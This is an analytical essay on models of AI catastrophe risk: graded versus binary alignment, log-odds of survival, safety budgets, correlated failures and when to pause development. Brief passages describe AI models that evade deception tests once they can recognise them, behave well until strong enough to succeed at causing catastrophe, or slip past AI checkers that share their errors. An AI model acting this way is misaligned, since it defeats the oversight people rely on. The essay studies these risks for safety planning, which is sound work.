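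Both versions remove a little under half of the cumulative hazard, but risk falls by 24 percentage points in the version with the higher starting risk and by 11 in the other. Safety work is not always worth more when the danger is greater, though. If the risk started at 99.3 percent, the same proportional cut in hazard would leave it at about 92 percent, a fall of only 7 points.

The yield matters about as much as the starting risk. A similar rule in Gan's main paper moves customers' computing power to safety research without changing capability research. It lowers a 75 percent risk by 29 percentage points at the fitted yield, by 15 at half that yield, and by 7 at a quarter of it. Someone who doubts the 8.3 percent figure can therefore scale the benefit down almost in proportion.

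### Does knowledge from weak models protect against strong ones?

All of these results assume that what researchers learn from today's models will work just as well on much stronger ones. The results depend heavily on this assumption because the last and strongest models produce most of the danger. Knowledge that becomes less useful as capabilities advance would help least with those models.

Gan tests this by letting part of the safety stock disappear as capability rises, so that half of what researchers know at the start still applies at the end. Halving the stock removes less than half of the protection. For example, methods that cut the hazard by 75 percent on the first model would cut it by 50 percent on the last. With this loss, moving customers' computing power to safety research lowers the risk by 21 points instead of 29, and a year of intensive safety research before capabilities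 advance further lowers it by 44 points instead of 60. Early safety work loses about a quarter of its value in each case, less than it would lose if its yield were halved.

Larger losses would matter much more. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, adding 0.1 to S at the start raises the chance of survival by 3.5 percentage points if all the knowledge carries over to the final model. The gain is 2.2 points if half carries over, 0.9 points if a tenth does, and 0.4 points if a hundredth does. That last gain is as small as the one at H = 5, although the risk here is still 75 percent. So safety work can have very small returns either because the danger is overwhelming or because the work is done on the wrong models.

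In Gan's scenario, fading knowledge alone gives little reason to wait until stronger models are available to study. When half the knowledge carries over, the best time to begin a year of intensive safety research is about two months into the period instead of at the start, and the delay improves the result by only 0.03 points. Waiting is clearly better only if research also becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. The best starting date is then about nine months in, and the year of research lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45. Research that starts late can't reduce the danger in the months before it began, and it takes place when a more dangerous model already exists.

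In Gan's version of fading, knowledge loses its value smoothly as capability rises. Some safety methods may instead work well up to a certain level of capability and then stop working. A test that catches deception in today's models, for example, could become useless once a model can recognise the test. Suppose a method worth 0.1 of S fails completely halfway up Gan's capability scale. It then helps only against the first quarter of the total danger, and raises the chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points instead of 3.5. For the first fifteen of the eighteen months, its developers would have seen it work on every model they built.

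## When do the two kinds of model give the same answer?

A binary model and a graded model can give the same answer if the only question is how likely the world is to avoid catastrophe with a given safety stock, S. When nobody knows where the threshold lies, a binary model has a smooth success curve (the chance of avoiding catastrophe as a function of S), and a graded model can have exactly the same curve. The two kinds of model give different answers when people face the danger more than once, or can learn something from having survived so far.

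### How a step becomes a curve

The race that Armstrong and colleagues describe can be read as either graded or binary. A winner with precaution level s succeeds with probability s. In the graded reading, more precautions make success steadily more likely. In the binary reading, the winner succeeds if s is above a sharp threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A winner with s = 0.6 then has a 60 percent chance of being above the threshold. The teams face the same chances under both readings, so they choose the same precautions.

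Jones's spending model also has an equivalent binary version. In the baseline case, where half of the 1 percent risk is removable, the binary version has a 99 percent chance that AI is safe without any safety spending and a 0.5 percent chance that no amount of spending would make it safe. In the remaining 0.5 percent of cases, AI is safe only if spending reaches a threshold. That threshold has a one in two chance of falling within the first year's GDP of spending, a one in four chance of falling within the second, and so on. The binary version gives the same risk as Jones's model at every level of spending, so the best budget is also the same.

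The same translation works for any graded model in which extra safety work never lowers the chance of success. The chance of success with no safety work becomes the probability that D is zero, and any risk that would remain after unlimited work becomes the probability that no solution exists. The slope of the success curve is the probability density of D. Someone deciding today whether to pay for one more alignment team, with the deadline fixed, only needs to estimate that slope and doesn't need to settle whether alignment is binary.

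### An exact match for danger that accumulates

When danger accumulates and people finish all their safety work before it begins, the chance of survival is e^(−H0 e^(−S)). This turns out to be a threshold formula as well. (The derivation is original here and doesn't come from Gan or the other modellers.)

A Gumbel distribution gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x as

F(x) = e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

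where μ is the most likely value and β sets the spread. With β = 1 and μ = ln H0, the inner term e^(−(x − ln H0)) equals H0 e^(−x). If D has this distribution, the chance that S is at least D is therefore e^(−H0 e^(−S)), which is the chance of survival in the graded model.

The match makes sense if the threshold is the safety stock needed to prevent the hardest of the catastrophes that might happen during the dangerous period. Statisticians use Gumbel distributions for the largest of many random values, such as the highest flood of the year. Suppose most of these catastrophes are easy to prevent and a few are very hard. Each unit of S prevents a constant fraction of those that remain, as the graded model assumes. But the world survives only if S is large enough to prevent the hardest one, as the binary model assumes.

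With H0 = 5, for example, the most likely threshold is ln 5, or about 1.61. Each halving of the hazard adds 0.69 to S, so the third halving takes S from 1.39 to 2.08, past the most likely threshold. It therefore raises the chance of survival by about 25 percentage points, more than any other halving. In a binary model, this is the roughly 25 percent chance that D lies between 1.39 and 2.08.

The two kinds of model can give different answers if safety work continues while the danger is present. In one example, H0 is 4, spread evenly over the period, and a stock of 1.39 removes three quarters of the hazard. If the whole stock is ready at the start, H is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If the stock is zero until halfway through and then jumps to 1.39, the first half contributes 2 to H and the second contributes 0.5, so the chance of survival is 8 percent. Both cases end with the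 same stock, so a binary model that depends only on S(T) gives them the same answer. In Gan's scenario, research continues throughout the dangerous period, so survival depends on when people learn something as well as on how much they know by the end.

### The logistic success curve

Another S-shaped curve is more common in arguments about AI risk. It comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group he co-founded. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods. The startup's leader doesn't take security seriously. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give the leader a few tips, reasoning that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable.

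Coral answers that progress on such a project multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds start at 1,000,000 to 1 against, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which raises the chance of success from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent, still practically nothing. If a project starts with a 15 percent chance, Coral thinks it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30 or 80 percent. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15 percent chance to about 47 percent.

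| Chance of success at first | Chance after a fivefold improvement in the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. As *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains, taking log-odds stretches out the probabilities near zero and one, where small differences can matter a great deal. If each unit of safety work multiplies the odds by the same factor, the log-odds rise in a straight line and the probability follows a logistic curve,

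p(S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S0))),

where S0 is the stock that gives an even chance and k is the steepness. The marginal value of safety work is k p(1 − p). It is highest at 50 percent and falls towards zero at both ends. When k is very large, the curve is almost a step at S0, so the pure binary model is an extreme case of the logistic one.

Coral's figure of a million to one is an illustration, and the dialogue contains no data on how security projects turn out. It does give a reason to expect multiplication. A robust system needs many things at once, such as a leader who worries about attacks, enough time, and a design small enough to check, and fixing one achieves little while the others are missing.

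### Counting progress in log-odds

In 2022 Yudkowsky applied the curve to humanity as a whole. He thought the chance of surviving advanced AI was so close to zero that doubling it would add very little, and that people would struggle to stay motivated. He therefore proposed that they measure their contributions in log-odds of survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance adds one bit, however small the chance was. He also hoped this would discourage a habit he saw among pessimists of assuming that something unlikely was true because their plan depended on it.

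Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked the unit, because it lets people with different views of the danger agree about the value of a piece of research. In his example, a major theoretical success might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20 to 10 percent and Yudkowsky's from 99 to 98 percent. Christiano's estimate falls ten times as far in percentage points, but the two changes are nearly equal in log-odds, at 1.2 and 1.0 bits.

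Another reader of Yudkowsky's proposal argued for the unit by starting from a threshold. In this argument, alignment succeeds only if the quality of the research exceeds D. Nobody can predict the quality exactly, so the reader modelled it as an expected level m plus a random error. If the error has a logistic distribution, the log-odds of success are k(m − D), where k is a constant. Research that raises m by one unit therefore adds k to the log-odds, whatever the value of D. An optimist and a pessimist can disagree widely about D and still agree on how many bits the research adds.

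This agreement depends on the error being logistic, so log-odds are a neutral measure of research progress only under that assumption. If the error instead follows a normal distribution, a research programme that raises the expected quality by half a standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 2.2 when D equals the expected quality. It multiplies them by 3.1 when D is two standard deviations higher, and by more than 7 when D is four higher. The pessimist therefore credits the same research with more bits than the optimist does. Accumulating danger has a similar effect. Halving the hazard multiplies the odds of survival by 13 when H is 5, but only by 2 when H is 0.1.

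Readers also objected that the probability of survival matters, rather than its log-odds. People who want to survive should prefer a coin toss between a 0.1 percent and a 1 percent chance of survival to a guaranteed 0.5 percent chance, because the coin toss gives 0.55 percent on average. But its expected log-odds are lower, so someone maximising them would choose the worse option. They might even refuse to find out how bad things were, because learning it could lower their expected log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that log-odds are a guide for the short term. A gambler who expects many more bets does well to aim for steady percentage gains and avoid risking everything on one bet. He agreed that the long-term aim is the highest probability of survival.

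The objection is strongest for anyone dividing money between causes. A funder can use log-odds to rank two alignment projects that improve the odds by different factors, but not to judge whether either is worth more than preventing pandemics. A fivefold improvement in the odds raises the probability by 32 percentage points for someone who starts at 15 percent, and by 0.0004 points for someone who starts at one in a million. The first gain is about 80,000 times as large as the second.

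Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, accepted the curve but thought Yudkowsky was wrong about where the world was on it. He thought humanity had more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He argued that AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, and that simple measures might work if people were lucky, such as training some AIs to report dangers in others or testing systems aggressively before release. Karnofsky compared these measures to a bednet with holes, which can still prevent malaria. He admitted that many people would find his view vague and wishful.

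On a logistic curve, a small amount of safety work is worth 36 percent as much when the chance of success is 10 percent as when it is 50 percent. When the chance is one in a million, the same work is worth 250,000 times less than at 50 percent. Karnofsky can therefore conclude that ordinary safety work is valuable without being optimistic, as long as the chance of success isn't tiny.

The two positions also lead to different kinds of work. Karnofsky noticed that people who expect doom without a miracle tend to care only about buying time and finding exceptionally brilliant researchers. If the world is on the steep part of the curve, more ordinary work also helps, such as improving security, setting standards, and building good relations with regulators.

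### What an S-shaped curve does to a budget

Cook and Corlouer use the logistic curve in their model of safety spending. Their version of S is "preparedness", which combines technical research with influence over AI developers. The user enters the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately and the steepness of the curve. That chance is 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium-difficulty case, and 4 percent in the hard case.

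The model then finds the best spending plan for different starting budgets. A plan's score is its probability of success, averaged over possible AGI dates and reduced by 2 percent for each year of waiting, to allow for other disasters. With $4 billion, the paper's 2022 estimate of the money available for reducing AI risk, the best plan scores 0.317. The score is 0.092 with a tenth of that budget and 0.668 with ten times as much.

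The best time to spend also depends on the size of the budget. A rich funder can spend right away to reach the steep middle of the curve. A funder with a tenth of the budget can't reach it yet, so the best plan is to save, let the money grow, and try later. In one hard case, the chance of success would be only 0.1 percent if AGI arrived immediately. The best plan in the model is then to save for later decades, even though AGI will probably arrive by 2030. This plan almost certainly fails if AGI arrives by then, but it gives the funder a real chance if AGI arrives later. If the funder could never afford to reach the steep part, saving for it is pointless and a steadier rate of spending is best.

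In Cook and Corlouer's results, extra safety spending achieves less per dollar as the total grows, although an S-shaped curve might suggest that the first few million dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more. Going from $40 million to $400 million adds about 1.3 points per $100 million, going from there to $4 billion adds about 0.6, and going on to $40 billion adds about 0.1. The curve is S-shaped in preparedness, but preparedness becomes more and more expensive, since doubling a year's research spending speeds up the growth of the research stock by only 23 percent. The shape of the success curve and the price of safety work therefore need separate estimates.

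These scores apply only to worlds that funders can influence, because Cook and Corlouer ask users to leave out worlds where AI is certain to go well, or badly, whatever anyone does. Leaving those worlds out changes the benefit of every plan in the same proportion, so it affects how much the spending is worth but not when to spend. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of being in a world that funders can influence should halve the gain from having $4 billion instead of $400 million, from 22.5 points to about 11.

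The model's numbers are rough. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each of the roughly forty inputs, "sometimes no more". About half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the model appeared. Halving the estimate lowers the score from 0.317 to 0.219.

### Ten separate risks or one shared flaw

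A success curve gives the chance of getting through the whole dangerous period, but not how the risk is divided among the occasions on which something could go wrong. Suppose developers deploy ten AI systems, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If the systems either all share one hidden flaw or all lack it, they fail together or not at all, and the chance is 5 percent.

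When failures are independent, each of the ten deployments in effect has its own threshold and the safety stock has to exceed the highest, whereas a shared flaw gives all ten a single threshold. A shared flaw may cause failures only some of the time. The middle row of the table assumes a 10 percent chance that the flaw exists, and that a flawed system fails half the time.

| How the failures are connected | Risk from the first deployment | Risk of at least one failure in ten | Risk from the fourth after three safe ones |
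|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Shared flaw that causes failure half the time | 5% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Shared flaw that always causes failure | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The people in this table agree about the first deployment and disagree only about repeated deployments. Two people can also agree on the total risk but disagree about its sources. If one expects ten independent risks of 5 percent and the other expects a 40 percent chance of a shared flaw that always causes failure, both put the total risk at about 40 percent, so their success curves can be identical.

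They should react very differently to good news. After one safe deployment, the person who expects independent failures still sees a 37 percent risk in the other nine. The person who feared a shared flaw now knows it isn't there, and sees no risk at all. Survival so far is therefore much stronger evidence of safety if alignment is a single problem that people have either solved or not. (Someone who expects independent failures but doubts the 5 percent figure would also learn something from a safe deployment, though less.)

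A test for whether alignment is solved is also worth more to the person who fears a shared flaw. If developers had a perfect way to test in advance whether a particular deployment would end in catastrophe, and cancelled the deployments if it would, one test would remove the whole 40 percent risk from a shared flaw. With independent failures, it would lower the total risk only from 40 to 37 percent, and developers would have to test all ten systems to remove the rest. Research on how to recognise a solution could then matter more than the shape of the success curve suggests.

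Both advantages depend on the flaw being visible in the systems people have tested or used. But an AI might behave well only because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. All ten systems could then share a flaw that causes a catastrophe only in the tenth, the first one strong enough to succeed. In that case, nine safe deployments would be almost no evidence that the tenth would be safe.

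### When safety measures fail together

Shared flaws lower the chance that at least one of many systems will fail. But they raise the chance of catastrophe when safety measures back each other up, so that a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single technique, so the other nine add no protection.

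Dung and Mai contrast defence in depth with an older approach to safety research, which they call the "unitary model". In the unitary model, researchers look for a single extremely dependable technique, much as they look for the solution to alignment in a binary model. Defence in depth combines several imperfect techniques so that each can catch what the others miss. Dung and Mai prefer it because no known technique is dependable enough by itself.

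In the simplest graded model, each unit of safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. This fits defence in depth only when the techniques fail independently, so that each of the ten techniques removes 90 percent of the risk the others leave. If there is also a 1 percent chance of some condition that defeats every technique, adding more techniques can't reduce the risk below 1 percent. Jones's model also has a level below which the risk can't fall, and shared failure is one possible reason for it.

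Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, to find out how much the techniques' failures overlap. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several techniques at once. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities could defeat techniques that had worked on weaker systems. Developers might also skip any of the techniques to avoid the safety tax, the extra cost of building a system safely. The comparison was theoretical and relied on Dung and Mai's judgement. It also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might fail under different conditions.

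Experiments on today's models also find shared failures, though much more ordinary ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus of 48 programs that coding agents wrote to the same specification. Although the agents used 23 models and three programming languages, the programs had substantial failures in common. The paper also reports that across many pairs of models, errors become more alike as capabilities rise, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. This is a problem for plans in which one AI checks another, because the checker may miss the mistakes that the first AI tends to make.

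Some real AI failures have a common cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's point of view, describes a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customers' data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a widely used model can spread to all the applications that depend on it. But AI systems don't share every fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that AI companies maintain several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider.

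This evidence doesn't measure how often catastrophic failures would coincide, but it does make full independence a poor assumption. Whether failures coincide affects which safety work to fund. Suppose developers already have a technique that fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second that fails equally often, and always on the same occasions, leaves the risk at 10 percent. Adding one that fails 40 percent of the time for unrelated reasons cuts the risk to 4 percent. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions as other techniques.

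## How does the choice change the case for slowing capabilities?

Slowing capabilities postpones the deadline, T, which gives safety researchers more time but also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that a safe superintelligence could have removed. In a binary model, the extra time helps only if researchers use it to finish solving alignment. In a graded model, each extra month lowers the risk from AI a little, and people have to decide when that reduction no longer justifies another month of exposure to the other dangers.

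### A pause that has to reach the solution

Suppose dangerous AI arrives in 2030 and researchers solve alignment in 2033. In the binary model, a delay of one or two years changes nothing, a delay of three years turns certain failure into certain success, and a fourth year adds nothing. A government that could sustain a pause for only two years would have no reason to start one.

Nobody knows the gap between the two dates, so the value of a delay depends on the chance that the solution arrives during it. Suppose someone gives a 40 percent chance that the solution arrives before the deadline, a 10 percent chance that it arrives in the two years after, and a 50 percent chance that it arrives later or never. A two-year delay then raises the chance of success from 40 to 50 percent. If the 10 percent fell in the third and fourth years instead, a two-year delay would achieve nothing and a four-year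 delay would add the full 10 points. People with a binary view can therefore favour a short pause, a long one, or none, depending on when they think the solution might arrive.

### A race between two clocks

The simplest way to model two unknown dates is to give each event a constant rate. Let s be the chance per year that researchers solve alignment, given that they haven't yet, and let c be the chance per year that dangerous AI arrives. The chance that neither has happened by year t is e^(−(s + c)t). Multiplying this by s gives the rate at which solutions arrive in time at that moment, and adding it up over all t gives

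P(solution first) = s / (s + c).

With s = 0.05 and c = 0.10, researchers need 20 years on average and developers need 10, so the chance of success is one in three.

The odds of success are s/c, so doubling s has the same effect as halving c, and either would raise the chance of success from 33 to 50 percent. Raising s by 1 percent or lowering c by 1 percent would add about 0.22 percentage points. Equal absolute changes have different effects because s is smaller than c. Adding 0.01 to s, a fifth of its value, raises the chance to 37.5 percent, while subtracting 0.01 from c, a tenth of its value, raises it to only 35.7 percent. Someone choosing between funding research and campaigning for a slowdown would therefore compare the percentage by which the same effort would change each rate.

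A slowdown can also slow safety research, because researchers learn from the strongest models they can study. If it halves both c and s, the chance of success stays at one in three and the outcome just arrives later. If it halves c but lowers s by only 30 percent, the chance rises to 41 percent. Amodei's view that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 amounts to a belief that s was then close to zero at any pace.

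A pause sets c to zero while it lasts. During a one-year pause, researchers have a 4.9 percent chance of finding the solution. That helps only in the two thirds of cases where dangerous AI would otherwise have come first, so the pause raises the chance that the solution comes first by about 3.3 percentage points. A ten-year pause raises it by about 26 points.

With constant rates, it doesn't matter whether the pause comes early or late. Suppose developers work at full speed and pause for a year only when they are about to build dangerous AI. They will need the pause in two thirds of cases, and it will succeed in 4.9 percent of those, so it is again worth 3.3 percentage points. A late pause is better if stronger models make researchers more productive, but it works only if developers can tell that they are about to build dangerous AI and are still willing to stop.

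Constant rates also imply that researchers who have worked for twenty years are no closer to a solution than when they began. This might be true of a problem that needs one lucky idea. But if the work accumulates towards the threshold, D, s rises over time, and a pause is worth more because the race resumes with a higher s.

### When a graded delay stops paying

In a graded model, the benefit of waiting builds up gradually, so people need a rule for when to stop waiting. Damon Binder worked out a simple rule in 2021, and Bostrom lists his work among earlier work on the question. In Binder's model, people can build superintelligence whenever they choose. If it is aligned, it protects them from every other threat; otherwise, everyone dies. Until they build it, they face a background risk of extinction, b, from causes such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

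Let p(t) be the chance that a system built at time t is aligned. Humanity has to survive until then and also build an aligned system, so the chance of a good outcome is

W(t) = e^(−bt) p(t).

The slope of e^(−bt) p(t) is e^(−bt) (p′ − bp). It is positive, and people should therefore wait, as long as the proportional gain in the chance of success, p′/p, is greater than the background risk, b.

Suppose the risk from AI, r, falls continuously at a rate of k a year, while waiting carries a risk of b a year. The best time to deploy is when r has fallen to b/(k + b), which is about 1 percent if k is 10 percent and b is 0.1 percent. The starting risk affects how long people wait but not the level at which they stop. They wait about 23 years if the risk starts at 10 percent and about 39 if it starts at 50 percent. In the first case, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 90 to 96.7 percent,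 and most of the remaining risk comes from the wait itself.

Different groups will be willing to deploy at different levels of AI risk. A government that fears a nuclear war may care mainly about its own survival and act as if b were 1 percent a year. It would then deploy at an AI risk of about 9 percent. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could increase the total danger if it made AI safe enough to tempt such a government but still too risky for humanity as a whole. This is a worry only if somebody more careful would otherwise have deployed first. If not, the government would have deployed at 9 percent anyway, a little later.

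### The same decision with a threshold

Now suppose the AI risk stays at 10 percent until a known date τ years from now, when researchers solve alignment and the risk drops to zero. With the same background risk of 0.1 percent a year, waiting until then gives a chance of success of e^(−0.001τ), while deploying now gives 90 percent. These are equal when τ is about 105 years, so people should wait if the solution is 104 years away but deploy now if it is 106 years away.

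They should also never stop partway. If the solution is 60 years off and people give up after 50, their chance of success is 85.6 percent, which is worse than if they had deployed at the start. Under the graded rule, by contrast, stopping after 15 years instead of 23 would lose only a little. (In the pure binary model, where deploying too early always fails, people should wait for the solution however long it takes.)

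Most of this contrast comes from knowing when alignment is solved. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is still unsolved and that, if so, it gets solved at a rate of 10 percent a year without anyone being able to tell when. The chance that a deployment fails then falls by 10 percent a year, as in the graded example, so the best time to deploy is again after 23 years.

If researchers can recognise a solution, they should deploy at once if they already have one and otherwise wait for it. Waiting succeeds if the solution arrives before a catastrophe from background risk, rather than before dangerous AI, and the chance of that is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or 99 percent. Being able to recognise a solution therefore raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, even though researchers solve the problem no faster.

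### Beckstead's comparison with other risks

Nick Beckstead applied survey numbers to this trade-off in a 2015 blog post, GiveWell's *Differential technological development*. The median participant at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe AI would end this non-AI risk. Under these assumptions, each year sooner that AI arrives removes 0.164 points of other risk.

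To estimate how much arriving sooner would increase AI risk, he imagined that twenty more years of safety research would halve that risk, from 5 to 2.5 percent. Losing one of those years would add 0.125 percentage points on average. Even with this increase, speeding up AI by a year would lower the total risk by about 0.04 points.

Beckstead didn't treat this as an argument for speeding up AI. He called the net effect very unclear and had little confidence in the survey's estimates. The result is also sensitive to how large the risk from AI is compared with other risks. Losing one of the twenty years raises the AI risk by 2.5 percent of its starting value, which is less than the 3.3 percent needed to cancel the benefit of arriving sooner. But if the AI risk were as large as all the other risks together, an increase of 1.2 percent would cancel the benefit, and if it were ten times as large,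 0.12 percent would. In both cases, speeding up does more harm than good.

With a threshold, delay can lower the total risk even if the survey numbers are right. The 0.125 figure spreads the benefit of research evenly over twenty years. Suppose instead that all 2.5 points come from one discovery with a known date. Each year of delay adds 0.164 points of risk, so waiting for the discovery lowers the total risk if it would come within about 15 years after AI's expected arrival. If it would come one year after, a one-year delay lowers the total risk by 2.3 points. If it would come twenty years after, waiting for it raises the total risk by 0.8 points.

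If the discovery is equally likely in each of the twenty years, the next year has a one in twenty chance of removing 2.5 points. The expected reduction is again 0.125 points, which supports Beckstead's slight preference for speed. People who think the chance of a discovery in the coming year is above about 6.6 percent should prefer a year's delay.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In his 2026 model, Bostrom replaces the risk of extinction from other causes with the much larger ordinary risk of death. He counts only people alive today. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if a safe superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97 percent. If safe superintelligence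 added only 20 years of life, that limit would fall to 33 percent.

People can also wait while safety work lowers the risk. The table gives some of the delays that Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
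| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When safety improves very slowly, people die of other causes faster than the launch becomes safer, so waiting isn't worthwhile unless the initial risk is extreme. When it improves very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that further waiting reduces it little. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is zero if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent, and one year if it falls by 99 percent.

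The delays closely match Binder's rule with a background risk of 2.5 percent a year, the yearly chance of dying for someone expected to live another 40 years. At that background risk, if AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches about 19 percent, compared with 1 percent in Binder's example. The two models differ mainly in how much harm they assume waiting does.

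The results also depend on how people value the future. If they discount later years of life by 3 percent a year, centuries of extra life are worth much less to them today. Someone who starts with a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year should then wait 29 years instead of launching immediately. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is again the better choice.

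In Bostrom's more elaborate model, safety progress can speed up once researchers have a system that is ready to deploy. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the rapid progress ends. If AGI would otherwise be five years away, with slow safety progress until then, people who could choose its date would do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it.

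A threshold would justify longer waits in some cases. Suppose the risk stayed at 50 percent until a known date and then disappeared. Under Bostrom's simplest assumptions, people should wait for that date if it is at most about 29 years away. With a starting risk of 20 percent, they should wait up to about nine years, compared with the eight months in the table. If the date is beyond the limit for their starting risk, they should launch at once.

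Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he adds that a real pause could backfire in ways his calculations leave out. People might pause too early, find it pointless, and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful organisations, or hardware might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended.

### Who counts, and who decides

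In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström strongly objects to Bostrom's choice to count only people alive today, and notes how much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed future generations. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the wider question for later. Häggström thinks the caveat lets Bostrom disown conclusions that his paper still spreads. Bostrom has told readers that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance.

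This objection makes the recommended wait much longer. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival must weigh AI risk against the risk of extinction from other causes, which is far lower than the ordinary death rate. Using the 0.1 percent above, if AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they should wait nearly 40 years, about four times as long as Bostrom's 9.4.

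Häggström also thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and is alarmed that policymakers might take Bostrom's results literally. These objections would apply even if every number in the model were correct, because they concern who has the right to accept the risk.

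One reader raised a related objection, that Bostrom's simplest calculation treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97 percent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Many people who would consider the gamble would find the certain deaths appalling.

### Why slowing down can add danger

Gan leaves out other threats to humanity, but waiting still has a cost, because it prolongs the state hazard from existing AI systems. Write F for capability, h(F) for state hazard, g(F) for step hazard, and t′(F) for the time spent on each unit of capability. With no safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard is

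H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ g(F) dF.

Speed affects only the first term. If each term is 0.5 at full speed, halving the speed raises H from 1 to 1.5 and the risk from 63 to 78 percent.

Gan tests two forms of slowdown in a world where safety research achieves nothing. In one, a limit on computing power for capability research lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 30 and raises the risk by 5.4 points. In the other, companies have to do their research with models 21 months out of date. This slows them most near the end, when the models are most dangerous, and raises the risk by 16.8 points. In a binary model, neither slowdown would change the risk.

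A slowdown therefore has to earn its cost through what researchers learn. For a pause after which development resumes along the same path, Gan values each extra month at

v = mA − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the remaining cumulative hazard, and w is the monthly hazard of pausing at the current model. At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so pausing lowers the cumulative hazard at a rate of about 0.117 per month.

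The hazard of waiting shrinks as researchers learn, and a twelve-month pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.875, which reduces the risk from 75 to 40 percent. But Gan used the 40 percent figure as an input to set the productivity of safety research, so it is not evidence that a real pause would work so well.

Under the same assumptions, the benefit of a pause builds up month by month in the graded model. The first month lowers the risk by 3 percentage points and the twelfth by 2.5. If the pause collapsed after six months, the risk would still have fallen from 75 to 57 percent. In a binary model where the solution is exactly a year late, a pause that collapsed even after eleven months would have achieved nothing. Someone who doubts that governments can sustain a long pause therefore has much more reason to support one if safety is graded.

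A pause at the start of Gan's scenario would reduce the total danger even if safety research were about fifty times less productive than he assumes, because the first model is not very dangerous and nearly all the hazard comes later. Later pauses are much less useful. If safety research continues at its usual rate, pausing adds more danger than it removes from just before month 16 of the 18. By then the current model is itself dangerous, and little time remains in the scenario for new safety knowledge to reduce the risk.

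That contrasts with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause at the end. Bostrom expects the finished system to make safety research far more productive, and he assumes the danger begins only with a single launch. In Gan's scenario, an advanced model is dangerous as soon as it is running. The best time to pause therefore depends on whether developers can study a powerful model safely before they release it.

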